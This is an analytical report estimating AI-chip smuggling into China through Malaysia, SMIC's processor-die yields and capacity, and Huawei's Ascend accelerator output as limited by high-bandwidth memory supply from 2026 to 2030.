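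The 132 online listings that CNAS found are a weaker check. If every seller had the average stock reported by those who gave a figure, the 57 listings for servers and 75 for separate cards would add up to about 98,000 chips in December 2024. That total is plausible if 140,000 chips were smuggled a year, but some listings were probably fake, and the largest sellers had little need to advertise.

### The gap in Malaysian trade data

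Customs records provide evidence that does not depend on dealers or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's Epoch AI analysis, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Smugglers have a reason to hide the destination when goods leave Malaysia but much less reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, so diversion would make China's recorded imports exceed Malaysia's recorded exports.

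At prices from Epoch AI's case list, the missing $3.2 billion would buy 128,000 to 180,000 H100e. The lower figure uses $25,000 per H100, the price implied by two smaller cases, and the higher uses about $17,700 per H100e, the price implied by the Supermicro case. This range is about a fifth to a quarter of the 660,000 estimate, which is reasonable for one route among several.

But lawful trade could explain some or all of the gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where the goods are going. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can therefore appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Malaysia builds servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reports that Supermicro's factory in Johor began shipping at the end of 2024 and can produce up to 5,000 racks a month.

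Some of those servers could have contained H20s that Nvidia sold legally before April 2025. The gap would disappear if less than a fifth of those $18 billion of chips had reached China in servers recorded as Malaysian. The two customs services may also have classified the same machines differently. Import values often include freight and insurance, which export values often leave out, but these costs are too small to explain a sixfold difference.

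Monthly figures could help distinguish between these explanations. If lawful H20 servers caused the gap, it should have shrunk after April 2025, once shipments already under way had arrived, whereas a gap caused by smuggling should have persisted or grown. The value per machine would also help, because an eight-chip server at $25,000 per chip costs $200,000, far more than an ordinary server. Finding the missing exports in Hong Kong's records would not settle the question, since the Financial Times's sources said smugglers used Hong Kong too.

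The gap could also understate smuggling. *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) describes servers falsely declared as electric components. If a smuggler used the same false description in both countries, the shipment would be missing from both sets of server figures. The trade data therefore support the view that smuggling through Malaysia was large, but they don't establish a minimum.

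### Larger claims since April 2026

*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments to China of about 240,000 banned chips worth at least $7.5 billion. The claim comes from two people who know the executive, and it's unclear how many of those chips were among Megaspeed's purchases. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If the claim is accurate, this network moved more chips than all 12 cases on Epoch AI's list.

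A newly discovered case raises the known share of smuggling, so it would be a mistake to add its chips to the list and divide by 25 per cent again. If the true total is 660,000 H100e and the known part doubles from 165,000 to 330,000, the detection rate rises from 25 to 50 per cent and the total stays the same. The estimate should increase only if the new cases are larger than the undetected smuggling already included in the model.

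Other new evidence could lower the estimate. Grunewald reports that Nvidia visited more warehouses and later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips, although two of the eight data-centre operators it had listed said they did not have the servers. Removing Megaspeed from the hand calculation reduces the total from about 610,000 H100e to 430,000.

The largest claim comes from the research company SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that the company's data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to a chip count at one kilowatt per chip, but the right conversion depends on the chip model and on whether the figure includes cooling and other equipment. Grunewald puts the Supermicro servers at just over 100 megawatts. By that rough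 comparison, 1.5 gigawatts is about 15 times as much, or 2.1 million H100e.

That is above Epoch AI's upper limit, though it may include chips that arrived in 2026. If the figure is right and most of the chips had arrived by the end of 2025, indictments and journalists had revealed less than a tenth of the trade by then. This is possible, but a total in gigawatts is not enough evidence to replace the lower estimates.

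### What enforcement may have changed in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate ends in December 2025. Epoch suggests that smuggling may have fallen since then because several large operations were disrupted, and governments in Southeast Asia have also become more active. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers in the free-trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport, waiting for re-export to another Asian country. The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport* puts their value at $12.9 million. Together with the shipment declared as electric components, the seizures total about $25 million. The trade gap averaged $133 million a month, so if all of the gap was smuggling, the two seizures equal about six days of smuggling.

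Investigations of buyers may matter more than seizures. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers, which would hold about 7,300 accelerators at eight per server. Malaysia began investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had re-exported its hardware. Such cases can close a smuggling route, but they also add to the known cases from earlier years, so a rise in prosecutions is poor evidence that smuggling rose in 2026.

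Demand remained strong. The price of an H200 server in mainland China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026, which could mean fewer smuggled chips were arriving or more companies wanted them. Chinese resellers were still advertising restricted chips in November, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. Some offered to send them to Russia through Hong Kong, so a chip that reaches a Chinese dealer does not always add to China's computing power.

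If smugglers moved between a quarter and all of their 2025 volume in 2026, they added 120,000 to 480,000 H100e. Adding that to the estimated 660,000 that had arrived by the end of 2025 gives a central range of about 780,000 to 1.1 million H100e by December 2026. This range does not include the uncertainty in the 660,000 estimate, which is much larger than the uncertainty about 2026.

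## Estimating how many processor dies China can make

Most smuggled chips started as dies from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A fully Chinese accelerator needs processor dies from a Chinese factory, most likely one of SMIC's. An analyst can estimate the supply by multiplying the number of wafers a factory processes by the dies per wafer and the yield, the share of dies that work. SMIC doesn't publish its yield or its capacity for advanced chips, so the estimate has to rely on teardowns, news reports and geometry.

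### How SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips

A factory prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls have kept them out of China. SMIC relies on ASML's older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193 nm light. The best of these are immersion machines, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

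A single exposure on an immersion machine can print parallel lines about 80 nm apart, but SMIC's densest chips need lines 32 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, worked out how SMIC closes the gap by taking apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. SMIC makes it on N+3, its most advanced process in production. For the thin ridges of silicon that form the transistors, the steps appear to be:

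1. Print lines 128 nm apart.
2. Coat them with a thin film, etch the film so that it remains only on the sides of each line, and remove the original lines. Each line leaves two, now 64 nm apart.
3. Do the same to the new lines, which leaves lines 32 nm apart.

This is called self-aligned quadruple patterning. SMIC also seems to use it for the finest layer of wiring, and a single doubling for the next two layers.

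Every round of patterning adds coating, etching and cleaning, and the factory needs further masks to cut the lines wherever the circuit has a gap. Wafers therefore take longer to make and cost more, and the same machines finish fewer of them. Each new pattern also has to line up with the ones below it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026) gives the alignment error of ASML's best immersion machines as 2.5 nm, about 8% of a 32 nm spacing. More steps mean more chances for a misplaced line or a speck of dust to ruin a die.

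The result is about half as dense as the process Nvidia is using for Rubin, its newest generation:

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | teardown |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | teardown |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | projection |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | projection |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Epoch AI |

The N+4 and N+5 figures are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could reach without EUV. N+4 would probably need quadruple patterning on more layers, and N+5 would need the power wiring on the back of the wafer.

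Comparing a single dimension can make SMIC look much more advanced than it is. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop processors, but Intel's process is far denser overall. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, another teardown, also found N+3 well short of commercial 5 nm processes. Density doesn't measure efficiency, though. Ahmad and Wagner report that one of Apple's low-power processor cores is 20 per cent faster than the Kirin's fastest core at whole-number arithmetic and draws 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5, although part of that difference comes from Apple's better design.

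### Calculating yield from die size

If fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = exp(−D·A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 70 per cent on one die yields 49 per cent on a die twice the size.

Epoch AI illustrates this with the Kirin 9020, an earlier Huawei phone processor with an area of 137 mm², and assumes that 70 per cent of the dies work. Then

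D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 = 0.0026 per mm²

or about one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon. At the same defect density, larger dies do much worse:

- 400 mm², the size of an Ascend 950 die: exp(−0.0026 × 400) = 35 per cent
- 665 mm², the size of an Ascend 910C die: 18 per cent
- 800 mm², close to the largest die a machine can print: 12 per cent

A 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 complete dies for the 910C or 143 for the 950. Each accelerator uses two dies.

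- For the 910C, 80 × 0.18 = 14 good dies, enough for 7 chips or about 6 H100e.
- For the 950, 143 × 0.35 = 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips or about 13 H100e.

Moving to smaller dies gives Huawei about 3.5 times as many chips and a little over twice as much computing power from each wafer. Nearly all of the gain in computing power comes from higher yield. If every die worked, a wafer of 910Cs would provide 32 H100 equivalents, compared with 36 for a wafer of 950s.

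These numbers are only illustrative, because the 70 per cent is an assumption. Defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than the random scatter the formula assumes. A common version of the formula that allows for moderate clustering gives 26 per cent for the 910C die and 41 per cent for the 950 die. Designers can also switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest as a slower model. On the other hand, SMIC made the Kirin 9020 on N+2, and the 950 needs its more complicated successor, N+3, which may have more defects.

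### Checking the result against reported yields

TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) cites a Financial Times report from early 2025 that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 per cent, from 20 per cent a year earlier. Huawei was aiming for 60 per cent, the industry norm for similar chips. The earlier 20 per cent is close to the 18 per cent calculated above. Tom's Hardware reports that four out of five AI dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei, fail to meet their targets, which is also a yield of about 20 per cent.

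The table shows what each of the reported 910C yields would imply for the 950.

| Assumption | 910C die yield | 950 die yield | 950s per wafer | H100e per wafer of 950s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% yield on a phone chip | 18% | 35% | 25 | 13 |
| Reported in early 2025 | 40% | 58% | 41 | 21 |
| Huawei's target | 60% | 74% | 53 | 27 |

The 40 per cent may be too favourable to SMIC, since Huawei was also using dies from TSMC at the time.

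Comparisons of factory yields often leave out die size. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) puts SMIC's 7 nm yields below 50 per cent and TSMC's at 90 per cent. But at the same defect density, a factory that gets 90 per cent on a 137 mm² phone chip would get only 60 per cent on a 665 mm² die. Comparing TSMC's phone-chip yield with SMIC's accelerator yield would therefore greatly exaggerate the difference between the two companies.

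A good die can still be lost when the manufacturer packages it with a second die and memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of Ascend packages work, which would cut the 25 chips per wafer to 20.

### How many wafers are available

Estimates of wafer capacity differ by more than a factor of two. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report from February that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at these nodes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimated that SMIC alone would have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. Some of the difference may arise because the Nikkei figure measures output and the SMIC figures measure installed capacity, and a new production line takes months to reach full speed.

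Nikkei's sources said China wanted 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. SMIC would not have to supply them all. Ahmad and Wagner say the government has directed SMIC to license N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, and heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* forecasts several thousand wafers a month there by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own fabs.

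Ascend gets only part of this capacity. At a 70 per cent yield, a wafer produces about 320 good phone processors, so 30 million phones a year would take 7,800 wafers a month, about two-fifths of Nikkei's total. Cambricon and other Chinese designers need wafers too. Patel and colleagues say SMIC has given Ascend a fairly small share because small phone chips make better business sense while yields are poor.

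Suppose a fifth of the wafers go to the Ascend 950:

- With 20,000 wafers a month and 25 chips per wafer, China could make dies for 1.2 million chips a year, or about 0.6 million H100e.
- With 50,000 wafers a month and 41 chips per wafer, it could make dies for 4.9 million chips, or about 2.5 million H100e.

Packaging losses would reduce both figures by about a fifth. Even so, the lower figure is large enough to suggest that processor dies are not Huawei's main constraint in 2026. Patel and colleagues reached the same conclusion a year earlier and called high-bandwidth memory the bottleneck.

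We can also use this kind of arithmetic to find mistakes in published figures. Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers have room for only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even if none fail, though the figure makes sense as millions a year.

### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

TSMC made a large share of the dies in the Ascend chips that Huawei has already shipped, although US rules barred it from doing so. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei got around the rules by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another Chinese company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, while Blablová and Rahman put it at over 2 million. SemiAnalysis also says that the US government, TechInsights and others took apart several 910Bs and 910Cs and found TSMC dies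 in every one. So few samples can't establish SMIC's share, but this result would be unlikely if SMIC had made most of the dies.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together these needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. TSMC's 2.9 million dies would have been enough for all of these chips. SMIC was also making Ascend dies in those years, and some went into finished chips, but the shipment figures can't be used to estimate how many it made.

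SMIC would need about 205,000 wafers to replace 2.9 million TSMC dies at the illustrative 18 per cent yield. That is more than ten months of China's total output at these nodes, as reported by Nikkei. At a 40 per cent yield, SMIC would need about 90,000 wafers. Past shipments therefore overstate what Chinese factories had contributed by 2025. They are also a poor guide to 2027 production, because SMIC has added capacity and the newer Ascend dies are smaller.

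TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it followed the rules. Blablová and Rahman wrote in July 2025 that TSMC was under investigation and could face more than $1 billion in fines, whereas SemiAnalysis describes a $1 billion fine as already decided. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026. They also believe that Huawei still gets network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies. If so, SMIC has more capacity for Ascend dies than if it had to make those parts too.

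### Chinese lithography machines

SMIC's output depends on machines ASML has already installed, so a ban on servicing them could reduce output more than a ban on new sales. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would ban both servicing and new sales for SMIC, Huawei and several other Chinese companies. It had not become law by August.

China has begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* identifies the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML installs about 130 a year. The Chinese machines need further testing, and Tom's Hardware reports that many of their critical parts come from Japan. It also reports that they could reach 7 nm through multiple patterning. They would do more to protect China against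 tighter export controls than to help it make denser chips.

EUV would be a much bigger change, because SMIC could print in one exposure what now takes several steps. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype machine in Shenzhen was producing EUV light but had not made working chips. TrendForce reports that the government wanted chips from it by 2028, though Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

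The latest public advance is a 15-watt EUV light source that Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled in October 2026. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that the company is three to five years from mass production. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts, so a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long to expose each wafer if everything else were equal. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts, which would take about six times as long as ASML's.

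Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely accurate mirrors and moving stages. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, thinks the announcements may be partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. China does have some advantages that ASML lacked when it started, including former ASML engineers and parts from older ASML machines. Still, anyone estimating Chinese chip production before 2030 should assume that it won't use EUV.

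### Larger packages

Huawei plans to double the performance of its accelerators twice between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the move from N+3 to N+4 to increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the improvement would therefore have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

Packaging more dies together makes each accelerator faster but doesn't get more computing power out of a wafer. The 50 good Ascend 950 dies on a wafer could make 25 two-die chips or 12 four-die chips. With the larger package, a single assembly fault can waste four good dies instead of two, along with all the memory beside them.

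Dividing the same area of silicon into smaller dies increases the number of accelerators a wafer can supply. At the defect density used above, 59 per cent of 200 mm² dies would be good, or about 180 per wafer. Four of them have the same area as the 950's two dies, so the wafer would supply about 45 accelerators instead of 25. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether China could offset its older processes by combining smaller dies with advanced packaging and doubled wafer capacity. However, using more dies means more data has to travel between them, which takes power and uses up some of the silicon.

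### LogicFolding

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack processor dies. Its technique, which it calls LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two layers joined by very fine copper connections. Signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one, which saves time and power. For its first partly folded phone chip, the 2026 Kirin, Huawei reports 54 per cent higher density, 41 per cent lower power use and a 13 per cent higher top clock speed. It aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

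Huawei's 2031 density target counts the transistors on every layer but only the area of one, so it isn't comparable with the usual figures for TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner adjust it to about 295 million transistors per mm². Counted the same way, an AMD accelerator with stacked dies would already reach 460 million in 2026. Kitty Fok of the research firm IDC China, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the broader theory behind Huawei's plan summarizes existing industry trends but could give Chinese chipmakers a new reference point.

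Stacking also makes the yield problem worse. If a factory bonds two whole wafers, it can't choose which dies to pair, and a stack works only if both layers do. For phone chips with a 70 per cent yield, about half the stacks would work. For 950-size dies with a 35 per cent yield, only about 12 per cent would. Two wafers of these larger dies would produce 18 good stacks containing 36 working dies, compared with about 100 if the wafers were left separate. Bonding failures would reduce the output further. A factory could test the dies first and stack only the good ones, but then it would have to place each die individually with extreme precision.

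Heat is another difficulty, since an accelerator uses hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps ten. Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in several generations of phone chips before first using it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Epoch AI points out that China has long experience in chip packaging and can still import most of the equipment needed for two-layer stacks. But Nvidia is expected to ship stacked accelerators in 2028, with layers made on a 1.6 nm-class process far denser than any SMIC can offer.

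## Estimating finished Ascend output from the memory supply

Even at the lower estimate of wafer capacity, Chinese factories could supply processor dies for about 1.2 million Ascend 950s a year. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies can make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for only about 240,000 of them in 2026. Huawei makes up the difference with foreign memory and a slower Chinese substitute. Estimating how many finished accelerators Huawei can make therefore requires tracing each of these supplies.

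### Why processor dies need fast memory

The Ascend 910C can perform about 800 trillion 16-bit operations and read 3.2 trillion bytes of data a second, so it has to perform 250 operations on every byte it reads to run at full speed. With ordinary server memory, which might supply 0.4 trillion bytes a second, the chip would need to perform 2,000 operations per byte and would spend much of a training run waiting for data.

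When the 910C runs the 70 GB model from the earlier example for a single user, its memory allows about 46 tokens a second. The slower memory would allow 6 tokens a second, no matter how good the processor dies were.

### How manufacturers make HBM

Manufacturers start with wafers of ordinary DRAM. They etch holes through the silicon and fill them with copper to make vertical connections called through-silicon vias. They then grind the wafers until they are a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, cut them into dies and stack 8 or 12 of these, with tiny solder bumps between the layers.

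Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* argues that assembling a stack is easier than making the DRAM dies, though CXMT's experience suggests that both are hard. It earned 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). But only 20 to 30 per cent of its HBM3E chips met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. HBM3E is one generation behind HBM4, the newest in commercial production.

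Small losses at each layer can explain a gap that large. If every layer has to work and each has a 96 per cent chance, an eight-layer stack works 72 per cent of the time. At 85 per cent per layer, an eight-layer stack works 27 per cent of the time and a 12-layer stack only 14 per cent. The lower yield of taller stacks may be why Huawei offers a 96 GB version of the 950DT, which Epoch AI thinks uses four eight-layer stacks instead of four 12-layer ones.

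US export controls cover some of the stacking tools. According to Epoch AI's list, the machines that fill the vias and some of the machines that etch them need a licence, but China can import most of the tools for grinding, cutting and aligning.

### The foreign stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, with 16 GB each, before the US rule of December 2024 took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei and that a fifth of finished packages fail and waste their memory. The remainder for 2026 works out as follows:

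- Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB = 166 million GB
- used by the end of 2025, for 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB: 97 million GB ÷ 0.8 = 122 million GB
- left for 2026: about 45 million GB
- 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB = about 280,000 more 910Cs

The result is very sensitive to the size of the stockpile, because Huawei had already used most of it. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* gives SemiAnalysis's count of about 11.4 million stacks, all from Samsung. If that was the whole stockpile, enough would remain for only about 150,000 910Cs. The stockpile would be 12 per cent smaller, but it would leave enough for 46 per cent fewer chips.

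Huawei can't put this memory into the 950DT. Most of it is HBM2E, an older generation that is too slow, and the 950DT needs stacks of at least 24 GB.

### Suspected smuggling

Epoch AI's figures for smuggled HBM are speculative, and it labels them that way. It starts with the monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It treats any revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory, converts it to memory at $15 per GB, and assigns 80 per cent to Huawei. This gives enough memory in 2026 for 80,000 950DTs. Smuggled memory also went into 910Cs in 2025, which would have left enough in the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026.

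Any lawful growth in the distributors' business would make these figures too high, and smuggling through other companies would make them too low. The figures also depend on the price of memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At $15 per GB, a 24 GB stack costs $360, which fits the older price. The new price is about $167 per GB, so the same spending would buy less than a tenth as much memory. Dealers further along the chain may have taken part of the increase, in which case the distributors' own prices rose by less.

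The same report says Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence of a shortage than of how much memory reaches Huawei.

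### Chinese HBM

The 2026 estimate depends mostly on two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, of Wuhan. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2026, up from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of the HBM made from CXMT's wafers. It also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

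A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so the wafers in 2026 accelerators are those CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only in December. If production rises steadily, it starts roughly 100,000 wafers in that period, compared with 360,000 in a full year at the December rate. Epoch AI says that accounting for both the gradual increase in production and the five-month delay cuts its estimate of domestic output by a factor of four.

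Even the reduced figure, enough for 240,000 950DTs, looks optimistic given what journalists and analysts reported during the year:

- In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) said technical barriers were delaying CXMT's mass production of HBM3.
- Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the product was still in testing and that mass production in 2026 was unlikely.
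- In late October, Reuters' sources said CXMT would begin limited HBM3E production within two months. With a five-month lag, nearly all of that memory would go into accelerators finished in 2027.
- In late November, Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

Downing notes that Huawei has not named the source of the HBM it ships under its own brand. CXMT or XMC could be making a custom product for Huawei without publicizing it, or the memory could be foreign. Until a laboratory takes a 950DT apart, the 240,000 figure is an estimate of possible output, not established Chinese production.

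### The slower memory in the 950PR

The 950PR, Huawei's other version of the 950, probably doesn't use HBM. It has 128 GB of memory, as much as the 910C, but only half the bandwidth. A purported photograph shows memory modules too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei probably used something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

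Using LPDDR let Huawei start mass production in early 2026, when Chinese HBM was hardest to get. It also saved HBM for the 950DT.

### The 2026 estimate line by line

Adding the four sources of memory gives Epoch AI's median estimate:

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | probably LPDDR or similar | 750,000 | 0.5 | 375,000 |
| 910C | foreign, from the stockpile | 430,000 | 0.81 | 348,000 |
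| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM (speculative) | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | | about 880,000 |

The 1.5 million total matches the number that Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. This match is limited support for the total, because half of the 1.5 million comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 950PRs.

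The number of chips nearly doubles from about 800,000 in 2025, but their total computing power grows by only about 50%, because each 950 performs fewer operations per second than a 910C.

Nvidia is on course to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of that, or about what Nvidia makes in two weeks. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei's share reaches only 6 per cent.

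Changing one assumption at a time shows how much the total depends on each:

| Change | Effect on the 2026 total (H100e) |
|---|---|
| No smuggled memory in 2025 or 2026 | −160,000 |
| No Chinese HBM in time for 2026 | −120,000 |
| 11.4 million stacks in the stockpile instead of 13 million | −105,000 |
| Every 950 performs like the slowest version Huawei lists | −95,000 |

All four together would cut the total to about 430,000 H100e, though they are unlikely to all be true. More smuggling than Epoch AI assumes would raise the total. A range of 600,000 to 900,000 H100e is reasonable for Huawei in 2026.

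Processor dies could also limit the total. The estimate requires dies for 1.07 million finished 950s, but the lower wafer-capacity figure allows for slightly under 1 million after packaging losses. If SMIC's capacity is that low, Huawei may fall short of its plan for the 950PR, which does not depend on HBM. The 950DT needs less than a third of those dies, so memory is its tighter limit.

### What remains without foreign memory

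Removing the 910Cs and the 950DTs with smuggled HBM leaves 990,000 chips, or about 495,000 H100e. Three-quarters of these chips are 950PRs, whose slow memory makes them poorly suited to training large models.

Only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM would come close to being H100-class. They amount to 120,000 H100e, about 0.5 per cent of Nvidia's output. In memory bandwidth, the same chips equal nearly 290,000 H100s, or 1.4 per cent of what Nvidia ships.

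A claim that China "makes 1.5 million AI chips a year" can therefore be accurate as a count of finished accelerators, but it is weak evidence of how many China could make without foreign memory.

### Output from 2027 to 2030

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. If the five-month lag stays the same and Huawei's share of the memory falls to 65 per cent, Huawei's 2028 accelerators would use about six times as many of these wafers as its 2026 accelerators. Epoch AI also assumes that yields improve, and estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

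Nvidia's output would be close to 100 million H100e by then, so Huawei's would still be only about 1 per cent of that. Memory supply would account for less of the gap, however. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory, and its chips would get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte.

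| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Combined | about 200× | about 100× |

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much foreign HBM as Chinese suppliers could sell it in 2028, its output would rise to only about 11 million H100e, or 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 per GB. At the price the Shenzhen broker quoted in 2026, it would cost more than $400 billion.

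The most optimistic forecast, for 2030, assumes that Chinese companies start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of that year and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also assumes that the Ascend 980 has eight times the 950's FP4 performance but only four times the memory of the 96 GB 950DT, so each gigabyte supports twice as much computing power. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

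Both assumptions are generous. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026* reports that Citrini, a research firm, forecasts 1.41 million wafers a month in 2030. With everything else unchanged, that would reduce the range to between 8 and 13 million H100e. According to the same article, China would have about 600,000 wafers a month if several plants now planned or under construction all opened, so even Citrini's figure would require capacity to more than double after that.

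CXMT would also have to give HBM a much larger share of its production. According to TweakTown, the company should reach 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, of which the 30,000 for HBM would be about 9 per cent. Raising that share to 30 per cent would mean making less ordinary memory than it otherwise could, during a shortage when ordinary memory sells very well. The Chinese government might press CXMT to do so anyway, because it wants domestic AI chips.

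### Huawei's accelerated roadmap

The forecast for 2028 uses Huawei's earlier plan, under which performance doubled with each generation. In September 2026, Huawei announced a faster plan. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) reports that the new plan aims for a sevenfold improvement over two generations. *Глава Huawei* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian-language report, dates the Ascend 960DT to early 2027, the 960PR to the third quarter of 2027, and the 970 to 2028. Huawei had previously planned to ship its first large systems with the 960 in the last quarter of 2027.

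Part of the gain comes from redesigning the chips for low-precision formats such as FP4. If the sevenfold figure refers to FP4, the improvement in H100e, which uses FP8, could be much smaller. The new design could still deliver more performance per gigabyte of scarce memory. The 970 has 288 GB, two to three times as much as the 950DT, so a sevenfold gain in FP4 performance would be a gain of 2.3 to 3.5 times per gigabyte.

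But the new chips also need better memory. The 970's bandwidth is 14.4 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the 950DT, and Epoch AI thinks this requires memory between HBM3E and HBM4. Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests. The Investor cites an estimate that CXMT is three to five years behind the leading producers.

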